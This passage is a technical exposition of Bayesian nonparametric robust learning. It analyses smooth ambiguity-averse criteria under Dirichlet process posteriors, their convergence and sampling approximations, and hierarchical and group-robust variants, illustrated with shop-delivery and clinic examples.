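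Duchi and Namkoong find that the larger penalty adds a bias of order √(ρ/n) to the estimated parameters. This bias is as large as the sampling noise, so their method loses efficiency in classical problems where the model is correct. The smooth premium usually moves the minimiser by an amount of order 1/n, which is harmless in such problems. But in some of Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, the larger penalty improved performance on rare classes while barely reducing it on common ones. They also construct an example in which their method's excess loss falls like (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for empirical risk minimisation.

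A learner can match the ball's penalty for a given decision by setting β = s/√(8ρn), which is about 0.035 in the example, but the same β won't match the penalty for other decisions. Doubling the standard deviation of the loss doubles the ball's penalty but quadruples the smooth premium, so the smooth criterion creates a sharper distinction between decisions with steady losses and decisions with variable ones.

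### The guarantees of Bariletto and Ho

Let p* be the true distribution of the data, θ* a minimiser of R_{p*} and θ_n a minimiser of the smooth criterion V. Bariletto and Ho's main lemma bounds the distance between V(θ) and φ(R_{p*}(θ)). For every θ, this distance is at most

M_φ { [n/(α + n)] S_n + [α/(α + n)] K + K²γ*/2 }.

- M_φ is the steepest slope of φ on the range of possible losses, and it converts an error in the expected loss into an error in its transform.
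- S_n is the largest gap, over all θ, between the sample average R_{p_n}(θ) and the true expected loss. It depends on how flexible the model is, and standard learning theory supplies bounds for it.
- αK/(α + n) is the most that a bad prior guess can contribute. Bariletto and Ho point out that K could be replaced here by the largest gap between R_{p0} and R_{p*}, so a good prior guess tightens the bound.
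- K²γ*/2 is the allowance for curvature, where γ* is the largest value of γ.

Because θ_n minimises V, its transformed expected loss exceeds that of θ* by at most twice this amount. Their finite-sample theorem follows directly. For any δ > 0, the event

φ(R_{p*}(θ_n)) − φ(R_{p*}(θ*)) ≤ δ

has at least the probability that

S_n ≤ [(α + n)/n] { δ/(2M_φ) − αK/(α + n) − K²γ*/2 }.

The allowance for curvature does not depend on n, which severely limits the theorem. S_n is never negative, so the guarantee is empty unless the expression in braces is at least zero. For the exponential transform, M_φ = exp(K/β) and γ* = 1/β, so δ must be at least (K²/β) exp(K/β) even when α is negligible. But the excess can never be larger than φ(K) − φ(0) = β(exp(K/β) − 1), so a δ above that is no guarantee at all. Writing x = K/β, the theorem has content only if

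x² < 1 − e^(−x),

which holds for x below about 0.715. So β must exceed roughly 1.4K.

At that threshold, the slope of φ at the maximum loss is about twice its slope at zero. The theorem therefore does not cover a learner who gives her worst candidates more than about twice the extra weight of her best. In the shop's case K is 1, so the theorem does not cover β = 0.5 or β = 0.1. Even at β = 10K, it cannot rule out an excess of about 10% of the maximum loss, however large the sample.

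Bariletto and Ho's convergence theorem avoids this problem by letting φ change with n. If S_n and γ* tend to zero, the slopes stay bounded and φ approaches the identity, then the true expected loss of θ_n and the minimised criterion both converge to the lowest achievable expected loss. The exponential transform meets the conditions on φ if β grows without limit. They also prove in the appendix that, for some sequences with β growing and α shrinking, the estimated parameters have the same limiting normal distribution as under empirical risk minimisation. They don't establish how fast β must grow.

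A Dirichlet process posterior already concentrates as n grows, so raising β as well makes the premium fall faster than 1/n. The growing β has been compared to the shrinking radius of an ambiguity set, but the radius, unlike the posterior, shrinks only if the learner shrinks it.

### Convergence with a fixed φ

Another of their results suggests that β need not grow. For each θ, if the loss is continuous in the data, V(θ) converges to φ(R_{p*}(θ)) with φ held fixed. The allowance K²γ*/2 thus comes from the proof of the lemma. That proof expands φ around the true expected loss:

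φ(R_p) = φ(R_{p*}) + φ′(R_{p*})(R_p − R_{p*}) + ½φ″(c)(R_p − R_{p*})²,

where c is a value between 0 and K. Bariletto and Ho then replace the squared difference by its largest possible value, K².

The argument from this point on departs from their paper. The posterior average of the squared difference is the variance of R_p plus the squared error of its mean, so by the variance formula it equals

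Var_p̄(h)/(α + n + 1) + (R_p̄ − R_{p*})².

A loss between 0 and K has a variance of at most K²/4. The error of the mean is at most

Δ_n = [n/(α + n)] S_n + [α/(α + n)] K,

which is the sum of the first two terms in the lemma. So we can replace K²γ*/2 by

(γ*/2) { K²/(4(α + n + 1)) + Δ_n² }.

If S_n tends to zero while φ stays fixed, this and the whole bound also tend to zero. The slope of the exponential transform is at least 1 everywhere, so the excess in the expected loss is no larger than the excess in its transform, and it also tends to zero. The minimised criterion then converges to φ of the lowest expected loss, and its certainty equivalent converges to the lowest expected loss.

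With K = 1, β = 0.5, n = 100 and a negligible α, the allowance for curvature falls from 1 to about 0.0025 plus Δ_n². The bound is still poor for small β because of the factor M_φ, which is more than 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### What happens if β shrinks with the sample

A learner who wants to keep a noticeable hedge might lower β as data accumulate. If β falls in proportion to 1/n, the hedge does not vanish as n grows.

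The reason lies in how fast the posterior abandons wrong distributions. Ganesh and O'Connell (2000), in *A large-deviation principle for Dirichlet posteriors*, prove that the posterior probability of distributions close to ν falls roughly like exp(−n KL(p*‖ν)). The smooth criterion multiplies the weight of ν by exp(R_ν(θ)/β). If β = b/n for some constant b, this factor is exp(nR_ν(θ)/b), so both exponents grow in proportion to n, and more data do not change which one dominates. The limit of the certainty equivalent is

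C(θ) → max over ν of { R_ν(θ) − b KL(p*‖ν) }.

In the duality for a fixed β, the opponent reweights a whole posterior. In this limit, the opponent instead picks one data distribution ν, with a penalty of b times the divergence of ν from the true distribution.

Suppose exactly 30% of the shop's recorded parcels are late at every sample size, with α = 2 and even prior odds as before. The table gives the certainty equivalent of the next-day promise under three schedules for β, each starting at 0.1.

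| Deliveries on record | β fixed | β falls like 1/√n | β falls like 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| 100 | 0.314 | 0.339 | 0.423 |
| 1,000 | 0.301 | 0.311 | 0.423 |

If promising delivery within the week costs 0.35 per order, the shop starts with that promise on all three schedules. By 100 records, it has switched to next-day delivery on the first two schedules, which is in fact cheaper, but on the third it never switches. This caution may be useful if the courier is likely to change, but the shop can't tell from its records whether a change is likely.

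The KL divergence here takes its arguments in the opposite order from Sanov's theorem, a classical result about samples. Ganesh and O'Connell explain that Sanov's theorem gives the chance of observing ν when the truth is p*, while theirs gives the chance that the truth is ν when the observations look like p*. The order matters for outcomes that have never occurred. If ν moves a share ε of the probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p*, KL(ν‖p*) is infinite, but KL(p*‖ν) is only log(1/(1 − ε)).

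If a courier is never late and b < 1, the opponent's best choice is a late rate of 1 − b, and the certainty equivalent tends to 1 − b + b log b. With b = 0.1, that is 0.67, so a shop with a million punctual deliveries on record and β = 0.1/n would value the next-day promise as if about two parcels in three would be late. The limit is the same for any fixed, positive α. With α = 0, the posterior gives late parcels no probability and the certainty equivalent is zero.

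The limit holds under these conditions:

1. The data space is compact, which for numerical data means closed and bounded.
2. The base distribution p0 gives positive probability to every open region of that space.
3. The empirical distribution converges to p*, as it does with probability one for independent draws.
4. For each θ, the loss is bounded and continuous in the data point.

The shop meets all four conditions, as long as its deliveries are independent draws from one source. Linear regression with a normal p0 fails the first. Ganesh and O'Connell illustrate the problem on the real line with a true distribution that puts all its probability at zero. Moving half of that probability to a point k gives a KL divergence of log 2, however large k is. If the loss grows without limit in k, an opponent can therefore make the expected loss arbitrarily large for a penalty of b log 2. The fourth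 condition excludes the ordinary misclassification rate when the inputs are continuous, because that loss jumps at the decision boundary. On the second condition, Perrault's *Perturbed Kullback–Leibler Deviation Bounds for Dirichlet Processes* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that lets α shrink with n, as long as it does not shrink exponentially fast.

The theorem is about large samples, but similar bounds hold at any sample size. Perrault's paper gives an upper bound of exp(−(α + n)k) on the posterior probability that R_p(θ) is at least u. Here k is the smallest KL(p̄‖ν) among distributions ν with an expected loss of at least u. For the shop with ten records and u = 0.6, the bound is 0.18, while the exact probability is 0.03. A sharper bound that Perrault lists for the Beta distribution gives 0.07.

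Perrault, Belomestny and colleagues (2024), in *A New Bound on the Cumulant Generating Function of Dirichlet Processes*, prove a bound that applies directly to the exponential criterion. On a compact data space with a continuous loss, it implies that

C(θ) ≤ max over ν of { R_ν(θ) − β(α + n) KL(p̄‖ν) }

for every n. At β = 0.1, the right side is 0.436 for the shop with ten records, and the exact certainty equivalent is 0.428.

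This leads to a better guarantee than the one with the factor M_φ, although the paper does not draw it out. Pinsker's inequality says that R_ν(θ) exceeds R_p̄(θ) by at most K√(KL(p̄‖ν)/2). Substituting this into the bound and maximising over the divergence shows that the ambiguity premium is at most K²/(8β(α + n)). Since C(θ) is never below R_p̄(θ), and θ_n minimises C,

R_{p*}(θ_n) ≤ C(θ_n) + Δ_n ≤ C(θ*) + Δ_n ≤ R_{p*}(θ*) + 2Δ_n + K²/(8β(α + n)).

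With K = 1, β = 0.1 and n = 100, curvature contributes at most 0.0125 to the excess loss. If S_n tends to zero, the excess vanishes whenever βn grows without limit. A learner can therefore shrink β as 1/√n, which keeps the premium proportional to the sampling error, and still converge to the best achievable expected loss.

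## Computing and minimising the criterion

To use these results, the learner must evaluate V(θ), which she can't do exactly for most transforms. With plain averaging she needs only the posterior predictive, but with a curved φ she needs the whole distribution of R_p(θ) as p varies. In the shop example, this is a Beta distribution. With hundreds of different data points, R_p(θ) is a randomly weighted sum of their losses, and its distribution changes with θ.

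Such a sum is called a Dirichlet mean, and mathematicians still study its distribution, as in *Stability of the Markov-Krein Transform Under Classical Convolutions* (Mergny, 2026). *Means of a Dirichlet process and multiple hypergeometric functions* (Lijoi and Regazzini, 2004) expresses the characteristic function of a Dirichlet mean through a hypergeometric function of many variables. The exponential transform leads to the same kind of function, which is impractical to evaluate at every training step. Polynomial transforms are easier to compute. For φ(t) = t², the urn argument behind the posterior variance formula gives the value of the criterion directly.

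### Two sampling schemes

Bariletto and Ho therefore replace the integral with an average over N distributions sampled from the posterior. Each distribution assigns all its probability to a finite number of points. The draws do not depend on θ, so the learner can make them once and reuse them throughout training.

Their first scheme truncates the *stick-breaking* construction (Sethuraman, 1994), named for repeatedly breaking pieces off a stick of length 1.

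1. Draw T points from the posterior predictive p̄. Each is a randomly chosen observation with probability n/(α + n) and otherwise a fresh draw from p0.
2. Draw fractions B₁, …, B_T from a Beta(1, α + n) distribution.
3. Give the first point a probability of B₁, the second a fraction B₂ of what remains, and so on, so that point j gets B_j(1 − B₁)⋯(1 − B_{j−1}).
4. Give whatever is left to one more point from p̄.
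5. Average the loss over the points with these weights, and apply φ to the result.

The learner repeats this N times and averages. Without truncation, the first three steps would produce an exact draw from the posterior.

The *multinomial-Dirichlet* scheme treats all T points alike:

1. Draw T points from p̄.
2. Draw T independent gamma variables with shape (α + n)/T, and divide each by their sum to get the weights.
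3. Average the loss with these weights, and apply φ.

This also approaches the exact posterior as T grows. Bariletto and Ho recommend it because its weights are more balanced when T is small.

If α = 0, neither approximation is necessary. Each draw from the posterior then puts weights on the n observed points, and these weights come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1. This is the Bayesian bootstrap. Bariletto and Ho advise against it because it gives probability only to distributions on the observed points, although a finite sample gives only partial information about the true distribution.

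### Truncation adds caution

For stick-breaking, Bariletto and Ho prove that the computed criterion differs from V(θ) by at most

M_φ K ((α + n)/(α + n + 1))^T + ε

for all θ at once, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. Here M_φ is the steepest slope of φ, K is the maximum loss and ε is an allowance for random error. The proof requires a bounded set of parameters and a loss that changes at a limited rate as θ moves.

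The factor raised to the power T is the average probability left over for the last point. With n = 100, T = 50 and a negligible α, it is about 0.61, so a typical sampled distribution puts most of its probability on one point. At K = β = 1, the first term of the bound is 1.65, while φ only ranges from 0 to 1.72.

The multinomial-Dirichlet scheme has a smaller error at these settings, and we can calculate its effect on the hedge. Write a = α + n. The points are independent draws from p̄, and the weights w₁, …, w_T are independent of the points and sum to one. The variance of the sampled expected loss is therefore

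Var_p̄(h) · E[Σ w_j²].

Each weight has a Beta(a/T, a − a/T) distribution, so its mean square is (a/T)(a/T + 1)/(a(a + 1)). Adding up T of these gives

E[Σ w_j²] = (1 + a/T)/(a + 1).

The exact posterior variance is Var_p̄(h)/(a + 1), so the scheme inflates it by a factor of 1 + (α + n)/T. The same calculation for stick-breaking gives 1 + a(a/(a + 2))^T. With a = 100, the factors are:

| T | Stick-breaking | Multinomial-Dirichlet |
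|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 3 |
| 100 | 15 | 2 |
| 300 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 1.005 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.1 |

So the recommendation is right for small T, but stick-breaking is more accurate once T is about three times the sample size.

Since the ambiguity premium is roughly proportional to the posterior variance, a learner who sets β = 1 and T = 50 with n = 100, as in some of Bariletto and Ho's simulations, hedges about as much as β = 1/3 should, which is more robustness than the learner chose. For the shop with ten records and β = 0.1, setting T = 12 raises the certainty equivalent of the next-day promise from 0.428 to 0.515. If promising delivery within the week cost 0.45 per order, the shop would choose that promise even though its criterion favours the next-day one, and sampling more distributions would not correct the mistake.

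The multinomial-Dirichlet and stick-breaking approximations both overestimate the criterion for every convex φ. A draw from a Dirichlet process with concentration a is a random mixture of T independent draws from Dirichlet processes with concentration a/T. The multinomial-Dirichlet scheme replaces each of those T draws with a single point sampled from it. This leaves the expected loss unchanged on average but adds noise, which raises the average of a convex function by Jensen's inequality. Stick-breaking also adds noise, because it replaces the leftover piece with a single point sampled from it.

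Bariletto and colleagues advise keeping T fairly small for large datasets, to limit the computation in each step, and sampling more distributions instead. More samples reduce the random error but not the inflation. With 10,000 observations and T = 50, the inflation factor is 201, and the hedge is about as strong as if the learner had only 50 observations. She could multiply β by this factor, 1 + (α + n)/T, to compensate, but that would correct only the mean-variance part of the premium.

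A better remedy, if she can afford it, is to combine the Bayesian bootstrap with the prior. The splitting property that explains the upward error also allows an exact draw from the posterior to take the form

p = W₀P + W₁δ₁ + … + W_nδ_n,

where δ_i puts all its probability on observation i, the weights have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (α, 1, …, 1), and P is a draw from the prior. Only P needs truncating. With α = 2, n = 100 and ten stick-breaking steps, the average leftover probability is about 0.0003. But each sampled distribution now requires the loss at every observation, which is expensive when n is large.

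### How many distributions to sample

Sampling too few distributions usually has the opposite effect when β is small. At β = 0.01, the shop's certainty equivalent is 0.786, and late rates above 0.9 contribute most of the integral used to calculate it. Only about one draw in 800,000 from the shop's posterior exceeds 0.9. The highest of 300 draws is typically about 0.73, and the computed certainty equivalent cannot exceed the highest draw. The shop would therefore be less cautious than it intended, and its answer would change noticeably from one set of draws to the next.

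### The gradient step

Let R_i(θ) be the expected loss under sampled distribution i. By the chain rule, the gradient of the sampled criterion is

(1/N) Σ φ′(R_i(θ)) ∇R_i(θ).

Each distribution's gradient thus has a weight equal to the slope of φ at its current expected loss. Bariletto and Ho minimise the criterion by stochastic gradient descent, which updates θ using one sampled distribution at a time:

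1. Pick a distribution i that has not yet come up in the current pass.
2. Compute R_i(θ) from the losses at its T points.
3. Compute ∇R_i(θ), the average of the T individual gradients with the same weights.
4. Replace θ by θ − η φ′(R_i(θ)) ∇R_i(θ), where η is the step size.

Averaged over i, the step equals the gradient of the sampled criterion, but only because it uses all T points to compute R_i(θ). If the learner used only a few points chosen at random, she would follow the gradient of φ applied to a noisier estimate of the expected loss, which would bring back the inflation that a small T causes.

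Large losses can also make the steps unmanageably large. With the exponential transform at β = 0.1, if every distribution has an expected loss near 2, the steps are all multiplied by about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Subtracting 2 from every loss removes this factor without changing the best θ. Scaling the losses down instead would require scaling β as well.

### Convexity and neural networks

If the loss is convex in θ at every data point, so is the sampled criterion, because averaging and an increasing convex φ both preserve convexity. The condition holds for linear regression with squared error, logistic regression and support vector machines.

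The theory also assumes a bounded loss, but a convex function that is bounded over all of space must be constant. Capping the squared error makes it bounded but no longer convex. The learner can keep both properties by restricting the data and the parameters to bounded regions.

In the convex case, Bariletto and Ho bound the optimisation error. With the best constant step size, the average of the parameters over S steps has an expected excess in the sampled criterion of at most

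‖θ₀ − θ_min‖ σ/√S,

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ_min minimises the sampled criterion and σ² bounds the mean squared length of the weighted gradients. Curvature can increase σ by a factor of up to M_φ. With K = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is 7.4, so the same guarantee may take 55 times as many steps. The proof covers steps that pick single points at random with replacement, whereas the algorithm above uses whole distributions without replacement.

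A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the convergence result does not apply, and gradient descent may settle at a point that is not the minimum. The gradient formula still holds, and backpropagation can compute the gradient. Bariletto and Ho leave deep learning to future work. Bariletto and colleagues mention neural networks as a possible model, but their experiments use regression and support vector machines.

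If a large network fits every sampled point with zero loss, then R_i(θ) is zero for all i and there is no disagreement to penalise. Neither the criterion nor plain averaging over the same points can then distinguish between the many networks that fit perfectly. Only points drawn from p0 that the network cannot fit would make a difference, so p0 would matter much more than it does in a small regression.

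### A transform with an exact answer

For one family of transforms, the learner does not need to sample distributions at all. Choose a constant c above the maximum loss, and let

φ(r) = (1 − r/c)^(−(α+n)).

This is increasing and convex for losses between 0 and K. The criterion is then

∫ (1 − R_p(θ)/c)^(−(α+n)) Q(dp) = exp( −(α + n) ∫ log(1 − h(θ, ξ)/c) p̄(dξ) ).

The right side contains only individual losses and the posterior predictive, so minimising V(θ) is the same as minimising the predictive average of −log(1 − h(θ, ξ)/c).

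The equation is a case of the Markov–Krein identity. James (2005), in *Functionals of Dirichlet processes, the Cifarelli-Regazzini identity and Beta-Gamma processes*, credits the identity to Cifarelli and Regazzini and notes that such results also hold for Dirichlet process posteriors. Lijoi and Regazzini state it for a finite set of values, with the same signs as here. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) traces it to Markov in 1896. None of these works is about robust learning, so the application to the smooth criterion is derived from the identity rather than taken from a published method.

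We prove this by calculating the average of exp(S R_p(θ)/c) in two ways, where S is a gamma variable with shape a = α + n, independent of p.

1. With p fixed, the formula for the average of the exponential of a gamma variable gives (1 − R_p(θ)/c)^(−a). Averaging over p gives the left side of the identity.
2. Multiplying p by S makes the masses of separate regions of the data space independent gamma variables, and a region A has shape a·p̄(A). If the loss is about h throughout A, that region contributes a factor of (1 − h/c)^(−a·p̄(A)). Multiplying the factors together, and letting the regions shrink, gives the right side.

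Two outcomes are enough for a check. Suppose the losses are 0 and 1, the probability w of the second outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and c = 2. A uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), so α + n = 2 and p̄ gives each outcome a probability of one half. The left side is

∫ (1 − w/2)^(−2) dw = 4 − 2 = 2, with w running from 0 to 1,

and the right side is exp(−2 · ½ · log ½) = 2.

Undoing φ gives the certainty equivalent:

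C(θ) = c − exp( ∫ log(c − h(θ, ξ)) p̄(dξ) ).

The last term is the geometric mean of the gap between c and the individual loss. With c = 2, the gap for the shop's next-day promise is 2 for a punctual parcel and 1 for a late one. The predictive probability of a late parcel is 1/3, so the geometric mean is 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.587 and the certainty equivalent is 2 − 1.587 = 0.413.

The identity can also be used to test sampling code. In the shop's case V is exactly 16, but the multinomial-Dirichlet scheme with T = 12 converges to (4/3)¹² ≈ 31.6 as the number of sampled distributions grows.

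Training with this transform requires only ordinary software for minimising an average loss. The learner replaces h with −log(1 − h/c), gives the observations a total weight of n/(α + n), and adds points from p0 with the remaining weight. Small batches of data points give unbiased gradients, and the new loss is convex whenever h is. A point's extra weight in the gradient is proportional to 1/(c − h). With c = 101, the mislabelled point from the earlier example gets the same weight as under the exponential criterion with β = 1.

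This match comes from the curvature coefficient, γ(r) = (α + n + 1)/(c − r). To imitate an exponential transform near an expected loss of m, the learner sets c ≈ m + β(α + n + 1). If she keeps c fixed while data accumulate, her effective β falls like 1/n, and the hedge never vanishes. The loss must also stay below c wherever p0 puts probability, so squared error cannot be used with a normal p0.

James's results allow an exponent that does not grow with the sample. For φ(r) = (1 − r/c)^(−q) with 0 < q < α + n, they give

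V(θ) = ∫ exp( −(α + n) ∫ log(1 − u h(θ, ξ)/c) p̄(dξ) ) b(u) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and b is the density of a Beta(q, α + n − q) distribution. Now γ(r) = (q + 1)/(c − r), which does not depend on n. The learner can compute the individual losses once and reuse them over a grid of values of u. She gives up the simple average over data points, however, so a small batch no longer gives an unbiased gradient.

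## Which distribution shifts the criterion covers

These calculations fit the posterior to independent draws from a single source, so more draws make it narrower even if the source is about to change.

### A growing minority

Suppose a clinic trains a model on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom belong to a minority group. The loss is 0.9 for each minority patient and 0.1 for everyone else. When the clinic uses the model, the minority makes up 50% of its patients. This kind of change is plausible in medicine. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, groups patients in its clinical data by which combination of tests they had, and the groups' shares may change as clinical practice evolves.

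The expected loss is 0.18 in the training data and 0.50 in use. If α is negligible, the earlier variance formula gives:

- variance of the individual loss: 0.8² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0576
- posterior standard deviation of the expected loss: √(0.0576/10,001) ≈ 0.0024
- ambiguity premium at β = 0.1: 0.0576/(0.2 × 10,001) ≈ 0.00003

The shift raises the expected loss by 0.32, which is about 133 posterior standard deviations and more than 10,000 times the premium.

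Suppose the clinic could instead choose an even model, with a loss of 0.3 for every patient. The uneven model scores better on the smooth criterion at β = 0.1 (0.18 versus 0.30), but its loss in use is 0.20 higher.

A much smaller β would change which model the learner chooses. According to the large-sample limit derived earlier, the uneven model's certainty equivalent reaches 0.50 when β is about 0.00002. But the learner would then be just as cautious about any other set of patients with the same size and losses, including sets whose share will never change. The posterior allows the share of every such set to vary by about 0.3 percentage points and contains no information about which shares could move by 40 points.

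Li's error bound for empirical risk minimisation has three terms. One is proportional to the distance between the source and target distributions, another measures a gap between the two environments, and the third is a statistical error that decreases as 1/√n, where n is the number of source samples. More source data reduces only the statistical error.

### Building the shift into the prior

The learner could choose a base distribution p0 in which half the patients belong to the minority. The predicted minority share is then (0.5α + 0.1n)/(α + n), and the even model scores better under plain averaging once this share exceeds 25%. That requires α > 0.6n, so p0 must carry more weight than the data from 6,000 patients.

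If she keeps α at 6,000 and collects 100,000 patients, the predicted share falls to about 12% and she goes back to the uneven model. To keep the hedge, she has to raise α in proportion to n. She also needs p0 to describe realistic patients within each group, since it affects the choice only through the losses on those patients. The easiest way to get such a p0 is to resample her own records with equal weight on the two groups, which in effect reweights the training data. This can work well if she knows roughly what the new mix will be, but the curvature of φ contributes almost nothing.

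### Several sources

A learner with data from several sources has some evidence about how sources differ. *Borrowing Strength in Distributionally Robust Optimization via Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2024) gives the example of hospitals that record patients' health and the success of a treatment. Pooling all the records ignores differences between hospitals, while training a separate model for each hospital fails to use what they have in common.

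The *hierarchical Dirichlet process* is a compromise. The base distribution p0 is now itself random, and the model generates data in three steps:

1. Draw p0 from a Dirichlet process with concentration α₀ and a fixed base distribution H.
2. For each source s, draw a distribution p_s from a Dirichlet process with concentration α_s and base p0.
3. Draw the N_s observations of source s from p_s.

The sources resemble each other because they share p0, and a larger α_s makes source s more similar to it.

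If all N observations across the sources are distinct, as with continuous data, the posterior also has a simple form. The shared p0 follows a Dirichlet process with concentration α₀ + N, centred on a mixture of the pooled data and H. Given p0, p_s follows a Dirichlet process with concentration α_s + N_s, centred on a mixture of the source's own data and p0. To compute the criterion for source s, the learner samples p0, then samples p_s given p0, applies φ to R_{p_s}(θ), and averages the results over many repetitions. She does this separately for each source, so each gets its own θ.

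With a linear φ, Bariletto and colleagues show that the criterion has three parts:

[N_s/(α_s + N_s)] R_own(θ) + [α_s/(α_s + N_s)] { [N/(α₀ + N)] R_pooled(θ) + [α₀/(α₀ + N)] R_H(θ) }.

R_own is the average loss on the source's own data, R_pooled is the average over all sources, and R_H is the expected loss under the prior guess. With two sources of 50 patients each, α_s = 50 and α₀ = 20, the three losses have weights 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. Each of a source's own patients counts in both averages, and so gets 3.4 times the weight of a patient from the other source. As α_s grows without limit, the learner pools all the data. As α₀ grows without limit, the sources stop sharing information.

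For a source that already has data, the hedge still fades as N_s grows, because the weight on the source's own average tends to 1 and the posterior variance of R_{p_s}(θ) tends to zero. Bariletto and colleagues think ambiguity aversion should vanish with more data, and their guarantees compare the trained θ with the best one for the same source. If a hospital's patients change after training, its old records can make the posterior confident about the wrong distribution.

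### The multi-source experiments

The simulations use two sources with 100 observations each and 95 features, of which only five affect the outcome. The coefficients of those five differ between the sources by an amount that varies across runs. In linear regression, the hierarchical method had lower and less variable test error than ordinary least squares and than the single-source smooth criterion, whether that criterion used pooled or separate data. It was generally better in median regression too, but when the sources were most similar or most different, its advantage was mainly lower variability.

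Bariletto and colleagues also ran three experiments on real data. In two, they predicted diabetes from 20 features in pairs of age cohorts, with 50 training patients per cohort. In the third, they predicted the quality of red and white wines from 11 features, with 30 training wines of each type. They repeated the training on ten separate samples. The table gives the mean test loss multiplied by 1,000, with the standard deviation across samples in brackets.

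| Task | Source | Pooled training | Separate training | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | Age group 5 | 1.058 (0.226) | 5.270 (1.734) | 0.791 (0.049) |
| | Age group 8 | 1.036 (0.248) | 4.285 (2.312) | 0.744 (0.033) |
| Diabetes, support vector machine | Age group 9 | 0.793 (0.485) | 5.173 (4.005) | 0.520 (0.042) |
| | Age group 12 | 0.699 (0.246) | 3.582 (4.515) | 0.523 (0.014) |
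| Wine, support vector regression | Red | 0.687 (0.034) | 0.732 (0.093) | 0.679 (0.018) |
| | White | 0.743 (0.035) | 0.786 (0.040) | 0.717 (0.023) |

The hierarchical method has the lowest mean and standard deviation in every row, but its mean for red wine is only about 1% below that of pooled training.

The curvature of φ probably contributed little to these gains. The experiments used β = 1, and the losses in the table are around 0.001 before multiplication. If training used the same scale, a sampled distribution with an expected loss of 0.005 received only 0.4% more weight than one with 0.001, so φ was almost linear. None of the three experiments tested a linear φ, which would have shown whether the curvature mattered.

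Regularisation may explain more. In their single-source simulations, Bariletto and colleagues divided the loss by 1,000, and the values here suggest they did so again. In that case, a model that set every coefficient to zero, and so ignored the patients' features, would score 0.693 in the logistic experiment and 0.500 in the support vector experiment, better than every method in those rows. The hierarchical method shrinks coefficients towards zero through H, with a strength chosen by cross-validation, whereas the logistic baselines had only a small fixed penalty.

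All the tests used new data from the training sources. They therefore measure how much a source with few records benefits from the other source's data, but not what happens when a source changes or a new one appears.

### A source with no data

The model implies a lasting hedge for a new source. Bariletto and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from setting N_s = 0 in their posterior.

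Write a = α₀ + N, and let σ² be the variance of the individual loss under the posterior mean of p0.

1. Given p0, the new source's distribution follows a Dirichlet process with concentration α_s and base p0. The variance of its expected loss is therefore Var_{p0}(h)/(α_s + 1).
2. Since p0 is uncertain too, its own expected loss has variance σ²/(a + 1).
3. The total σ² is the average of Var_{p0}(h) plus the variance in step 2, so the average of Var_{p0}(h) is σ²a/(a + 1).
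4. The variance for the new source is the average of step 1 plus the variance in step 2:

Var(R_new(θ)) = [σ²/(α_s + 1)] · [a/(a + 1)] + σ²/(a + 1).

As the amount of pooled data grows, the second term vanishes and the first tends to σ²/(α_s + 1). This limit is positive whenever the loss varies and α_s is finite, so the ambiguity premium does not vanish.

The table applies this to the clinic's uneven model, assuming a very large pooled sample in which 10% of patients belong to the minority. The even model's certainty equivalent is always 0.30.

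| α_s | Standard deviation of the minority share in a new source | Certainty equivalent of the uneven model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.502 |
| → 0 | 0.30 | 0.670 |

The learner switches to the even model when α_s is just below 4. The real-data experiments covered only values from 15 to 120, and at 15 the uneven model's certainty equivalent is 0.204. Once records arrive from the new source, its posterior narrows and the learner hedges less, which is reasonable because the learner can now observe that source's minority share.

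The size of this hedge depends almost entirely on α_s, and the posterior for p0 is little help in choosing it. That posterior has concentration α₀ + N, whether the N observations come from two hospitals or two thousand. Many observations from only two hospitals can therefore leave almost no uncertainty about the average hospital. Bariletto and colleagues choose α_s by cross-validation on the existing sources, which selects the value that predicts those sources best but doesn't test how far a new source might differ from them.

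A small α_s also makes patients from the same new source identical implausibly often. Any two of them are identical with probability 1/(α_s + 1), or one in five when α_s = 4. A Dirichlet process cannot make the group shares vary widely between sources without this duplication. If the clinic knows which groups matter, it would do better to put a distribution directly on their shares and leave the distribution of patients within each group unchanged.

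Even then, the justification for hedging against new sources depends on how many sources the clinic has seen. If it has seen thousands of hospitals, it effectively knows the odds and should average over them, like the earlier company with thousands of similar shops. The economic case for φ is stronger when the clinic has seen only two or three, because the odds are themselves uncertain.

### Transforming losses across known groups

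Several methods skip the posterior and work with the average loss R_g(θ) in each known group or environment g.

*Group-level tilting* minimises

β log Σ w_g exp(R_g(θ)/β),

where w_g is the group's share of the training data. Li and colleagues write it with t = 1/β. This is the exponential certainty equivalent with a fixed distribution over groups in place of the posterior. More data make each R_g more precise but leave the differences between groups in place, so the hedge survives. For the clinic it gives 0.670, the value in the last row of the previous table. In both cases the learner considers a 10% chance that every patient belongs to the minority, which is more extreme than a change in the mix.

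*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) weights all groups equally instead. The uneven model then scores 0.831, because a group's influence no longer depends on how many records it has. The paper also shows that if each group has a bound on the gap between its training and true loss, a bound of the same form holds for the tilted loss at all values of t simultaneously.

Li and colleagues compressed credit data into fewer dimensions while trying to treat people with more and less education equally well. With t = 200, the two groups had almost the same loss, matching an earlier worst-case method. Setting t = 10 narrowed the gap less. They also used a negative t for groups that deserve less trust. In a simulation of 100 people labelling images, 80 of whom chose labels at random, tilting with t = −2 matched the accuracy of training without the random labels. A learner therefore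 has to decide whether a group's high loss comes from neglect or bad data before choosing the sign of t.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, is the limit as β goes to zero. It minimises

max over λ of Σ λ_g R_g(θ),

where the weights λ_g are non-negative and sum to one. Each λ is a possible mix of groups in use, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* explains, and the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The training shares therefore have no effect on the objective.

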